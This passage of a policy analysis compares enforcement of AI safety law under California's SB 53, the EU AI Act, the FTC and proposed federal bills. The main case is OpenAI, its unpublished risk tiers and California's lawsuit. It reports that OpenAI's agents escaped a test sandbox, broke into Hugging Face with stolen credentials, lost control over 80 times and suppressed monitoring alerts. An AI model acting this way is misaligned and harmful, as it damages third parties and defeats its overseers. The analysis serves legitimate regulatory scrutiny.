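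Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, replies that the talks "secured real commitments" that will help people understand and control how companies use their data. The ICO also describes its approach as "pragmatic, evidence-based and proportionate". Italy's experience partly supports this defence, because the ICO's talks produced changes at ten companies, while Italy's fine against one of them failed. The Garante can answer that its ban achieved results in weeks, and that the court never found that OpenAI had obeyed the law. Its order against DeepSeek shows that it still considers such bans worth using.

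In a new round of inquiries, the ICO has questioned OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta about reports of AI agents that bypassed protections and reached outside systems. It has also asked developers and deployers for evidence by 20 November 2026, and plans to use the answers in a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. The code could turn phrases such as "meaningful transparency" into specific requirements, so that the ICO could set deadlines and check whether companies have met them.

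## Safety laws for advanced AI in California and the European Union

Data protection law covers how developers use people's information, while newer laws in California and the European Union address the dangers of AI models themselves. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish their own safety rules and follow them. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. A watchdog group says OpenAI has broken the Californian law several times. California sued OpenAI in November, after the company's AI agents hacked another company, but the laws cited in the lawsuit's title are much older than SB 53.

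### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 is the milder successor to SB 1047, which California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). A version of SB 1047 included a Board of Frontier Models and compulsory outside audits from 2028, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but SB 53 includes neither.

California's SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Most of its duties and all of its civil penalties apply only to frontier developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The law covers catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model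 helping someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

| What a large developer must do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Review it at least once a year |
| Publish any material change to the framework, with a justification | Within 30 days |
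| Publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments for a new model, with the results | By the model's release |
| Send the state summaries of the risks from using its models internally | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Report a critical safety incident to the state | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |

A developer also may not make materially false or misleading statements about these risks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. It may not punish safety staff who report serious dangers.

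Ayres and Braithwaite described a similar arrangement, in which each firm writes its own rules and the government approves and enforces them. Under SB 53, a developer's framework has to cover ten topics, including how the developer decides that a model is too risky to release, but no official has to approve it. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives the incident reports, and only the attorney general can sue for penalties.

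### A penalty worth minutes of revenue

A fine of $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that only just qualifies as large, and far less for the leading developers. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (October 2026) calculated that OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning at a rate of $100 billion a year by July, so the larger of the two must have been earning at a rate of at least $50 billion. At $50 billion a year, $1 million is 0.002% of annual revenue, or ten and a half minutes' worth.

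Penalties can add up because the limit applies to each violation, and the law has no rule for counting violations. A missing document could count as one violation or as one for each topic it should have covered. But a company with $50 billion in revenue would have to pay the maximum 275 times to lose 0.55% of its revenue, the average share lost by the repeat offenders in Lund and Sarin's study of federal prosecutions.

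### The missing risk tiers

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI in September 2026 of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. Forlini (2026) explains in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had published a framework in May that sorts risks into three tiers in each of four categories: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, but published no risk tier for any of them.

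OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident" that it had complied. It had assessed the models under an older policy, the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. Under that policy it gave Astra the highest rating for cyberattack risk, "critical", so it was not hiding that risk. But according to the Midas Project, the older policy has no assessment for loss of control. That gap stood out because OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment in July.

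The Midas Project's case depends on the wording of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company names as its framework under the Californian law. OpenAI writes that it estimates risks using the tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and that it reviews the tiers for each category when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It calls its work on manipulation and most of the tiers for loss of control "exploratory". OpenAI could argue that assigning those tiers was not yet practicable, but it would then have to explain how it reviewed them.

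SB 53 also requires a large developer to publish summaries of the assessments it made under its framework and of their results. If OpenAI assigned Astra a tier for loss of control, the law seems to require it to publish at least a summary of the result. If OpenAI did not assign a tier, its defence depends heavily on the phrase "where appropriate and practicable".

OpenAI can defend itself better on cyberattacks and weapons, because the law accepts summaries inside a longer document and OpenAI's safety reports may already contain enough about those risks. The missing tiers for manipulation may not matter in California, because the law's definition of catastrophic risk does not include manipulation itself. OpenAI's framework covers manipulation partly because it must also satisfy European rules. The accusation is therefore strongest on loss of control, which both the law and the framework cover.

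The Midas Project had made a similar accusation in February 2026 over GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Fortune (2026), the group argued that if OpenAI found the rules ambiguous, it should have clarified them before the release. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, summarised the law's requirements as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. The attorney general's office replied that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

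OpenAI published the new framework three months after that first complaint. There is no evidence that the complaint influenced its wording. But a developer accused of breaking its own rules can rewrite them without permission, as long as it publicly justifies any material change.

A low penalty does not explain OpenAI's conduct very well, because publishing twelve tiers (four for each of three releases) would have cost almost nothing. Confusion between two overlapping policies is one possible explanation. Another is that a high tier for loss of control could have required expensive safeguards, since Forlini notes that OpenAI has committed to different safeguards for each tier. In that case the low penalty would matter. If each missing tier were a violation, the maximum penalty would be $12 million, which is about two hours of revenue for a company earning $50 billion a year.

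### From negotiated promises to a lawsuit

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, had been negotiating with OpenAI before SB 53 took effect. In October 2025, after an 18-month investigation, he obtained concessions over the company's plan to restructure, including a promise to prioritize safety. He announced them in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025).

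On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents used stolen login details and a previously unknown vulnerability, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). A coalition of 15 states soon demanded an explanation (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

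OpenAI responded in August by asking California to make SB 53 stricter. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the company had opposed the law before it passed. The company may have changed its mind because of the attack, but a stricter law would also bind its competitors, so spending on safety would put it at less of a disadvantage. In June, OpenAI had proposed turning SB 53 and similar laws from New York and Illinois into federal rules, according to the Institute for Security and Technology.

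Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of the month (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on 16 November. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI had removed safeguards from the models for testing, and it missed or ignored signs over several weeks that agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

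OpenAI objects that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It says that since July it has published a technical report, paid for an independent one, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) also reports that Bonta accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages, while the company says it has engaged constructively with his office.

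The complaint's title cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws instead of SB 53. Bonta may not have rejected the Midas Project's argument, though, because the unfair competition law lets the state sue over violations of other statutes. But SB 53 would have been a poor fit for much of the case. It penalises missing documents, unreported incidents, false statements and broken promises, but has no general penalty for careless testing. Its definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

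SB 53's enforcement section also provides only for monetary penalties. Under the older laws, Bonta can ask a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money people lost and give up profits. The unfair competition penalty is $2,500 per violation, so 400 violations equal one maximum penalty under SB 53. But if a court counted each of a million misled customers as a separate violation, the total would be $2.5 billion. Statutory damages multiplied in much the same way across the authors in the lawsuit against Anthropic.

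### What the Commission can do to a developer

The EU's AI Act sets separate rules for general-purpose AI models (those that can perform many different tasks), such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. Their developers' duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not punish violations for another year. The Commission's powers now cover any company offering such a model in the EU, wherever it is based, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

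These powers, set out in Articles 91 to 93 of the Act, roughly escalate. The Commission can start an informal dialogue, then formally request documents and information. If the answers are insufficient, or the Commission suspects a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then require the developer to comply with the law or reduce the risk, and can restrict sale of the model or have the model withdrawn.

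The maximum European fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. For a developer with revenue of $50 billion, 3% is $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times the $1 million maximum penalty under SB 53. Ignoring delay, a 0.07% chance of the full European fine has about the same expected cost as a guaranteed $1 million penalty in California.

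The Commission can also fine a company just for refusing an information request. If Bonta's account of OpenAI's answers is accurate, this power would be useful to him. When a company can withhold evidence with little consequence, every later penalty becomes less likely, because the regulator has to prove its case first.

Unlike Clearview, the leading developers have millions of European customers, so the Commission can threaten their access to the market. Italy's order against OpenAI and the national blocks of Grok suggest that developers take this threat seriously, though neither led to very expensive changes.

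The Commission does not seem to have imposed any fine or market restriction in the first four months of its new powers. That is not surprising, because its investigation of Grok under the Digital Services Act still had no decision after more than ten months. The Commission does not have to announce its requests for information, so it may have made some that are not public. OpenAI's framework would be an obvious subject for one. The framework also serves as the public summary of the company's safety commitments under the EU's code of practice for these models, and the Commission could ask OpenAI privately for the tiers it has not published.

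### Gaps in both enforcement pyramids

The table compares the two laws with the levels in Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid. Inspection isn't one of their levels, but a regulator often needs it to decide whether to escalate.

| Level | SB 53 | AI Act rules for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | No set procedure, though officials can talk to developers | Informal dialogue |
| Formal warning or demand | None of its own; the attorney general has used general subpoena powers | Requests for information, with fines for refusal |
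| Inspection | None; the state reads developers' reports | Evaluation of the model |
| Civil penalty | Up to $1 million per violation, through a lawsuit | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| Criminal prosecution | None | None |
| Temporary shutdown | None | Restriction or withdrawal of the model |
| Loss of a licence | No licence to lose | No licence to lose |

SB 53 provides very few enforcement steps between a developer's own report and a lawsuit, and no sanction more severe than a civil penalty. Attorney General Rob Bonta has used other laws to fill some of these gaps, but he has to persuade a judge first. The European Commission has most of the levels of enforcement, but it has not publicly used the upper ones against a model developer. Like the British water inspectors' threats, its powers may still influence companies until a company tests them.

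Neither law has a schedule of rising penalties for repeat offenders, though escalating penalties reduce pollution under the Clean Air Act. California could seek a larger penalty for a second offence because the amount depends on severity, but the limit stays at $1 million. SB 53 also makes little use of publicity. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the yearly summaries that begin in 2027 must be anonymous. Security is a good reason to keep details of a cyberattack secret, but OSHA's press releases worked by naming employers, which an anonymous summary cannot do.

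### Federal subpoenas and bills

The Federal Trade Commission is also using an older law. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) that the agency was investigating both companies for possible consumer protection violations. It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026) that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

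The agency polices unfair and deceptive practices, so it can examine whether a company's safety promises were true but cannot set safety standards for models. As in the Facebook case, the greater threat is a long-lasting order that makes a second offence expensive. Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

Congress has not passed a law on advanced AI, although OpenAI and Anthropic have supported a comprehensive bill (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares three proposals by members of Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and leave stronger state laws in place. The table also includes a draft that Anthropic circulated privately (The Next Web, October 2026, *Anthropic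 to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

| Proposal | How the government could stop a model | Other features |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Block a dangerous model | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Refuse approval before release, or block a dangerous model | Approval required for advanced models |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Block a dangerous model, or require limits on how fast capabilities grow | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for harm to third parties |
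| Anthropic's draft | Prove to a court that a catastrophe is imminent | No licence needed for evaluators; would override some state laws |

All four proposals would give the government a power near the top of the enforcement pyramid that California lacks. They differ in whether the developer or the government has to act first. Under the MONITOR Act, a developer could not release an advanced model until the government approved it, so delay would cost the developer money. Delay would favour the developer under Anthropic's draft, because the model would stay on sale until the government won in court. Anthropic said the draft's wording on state laws was not precise enough and would be rewritten.

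The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, a description that closely fits the attack on Hugging Face. This liability would work more like a damages claim than a fine, so the amount a developer pays would depend on the harm instead of stopping at $1 million. But most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months, and a victim would still have to trace the harm to a particular model.

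### Larger fines, inspection or patience

The main argument for larger fines in California is that the current ones are small compared with both the potential damage and the profit from breaking the law. SB 53 is meant to prevent incidents that cause more than $1 billion of damage, but the fine for failing to assess that risk is at most $1 million per violation. A developer that would earn $20 million by releasing a model a week early, before finishing an assessment, would still profit after paying the maximum fine for a dozen violations. A limit based on revenue, like the European Union's, would at least rise as companies grow.

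However, larger fines could weaken safety frameworks as long as developers write their own rules, because a company that fears a large fine is safest promising very little. The phrase "where appropriate and practicable" already gives OpenAI some room, and lawyers would insert more phrases like it if each broken promise could cost $1.5 billion. California could avoid this by requiring an official to approve each framework, or by setting some minimum standards itself.

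Inspection addresses a different weakness in SB 53, its reliance on developers to report their own failures. A company cannot report an incident it has not noticed, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack on Hugging Face from the victim. An outside inspector with access to OpenAI's monitoring records might have noticed the attack earlier. Inspectors would need to understand the technology and protect companies' secrets, and they might come to depend on the companies' staff to explain what they saw. Inspectors of chemical plants and coal mines face similar problems, but they usually have more settled standards to apply.

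Supporters of licensing argue that punishment afterwards is no use if the harm is catastrophic. A licence also puts the burden on the developer to show that a model is safe. But a regulator that can only approve or refuse may approve nearly everything, much as broadcasting regulators seldom close a television station. Licensing could also protect the largest developers from smaller competitors that cannot afford the process.

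There is also a reasonable argument for restraint. The California legislature wrote in SB 53 that it wanted to give the public evidence about advanced AI without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. Part of Bonta's complaint rests on material that OpenAI published itself, including an October report that its agents had suppressed monitoring alerts. If developers are sued over what they disclose, they may publish only what the law requires. SB 53 requires some reporting, but most of the 80 incidents may have fallen outside its narrow definition of a critical incident.

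The state can respond to complaints without immediately imposing fines. California could tell OpenAI publicly whether its framework required the missing tiers and set a date for publishing them. That would settle what the rule means before anyone paid a fine. A small fine with no explanation might be worse, because other developers would learn what a violation costs but not how to avoid one. From January 2027, state officials must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of the models and developers it covers.
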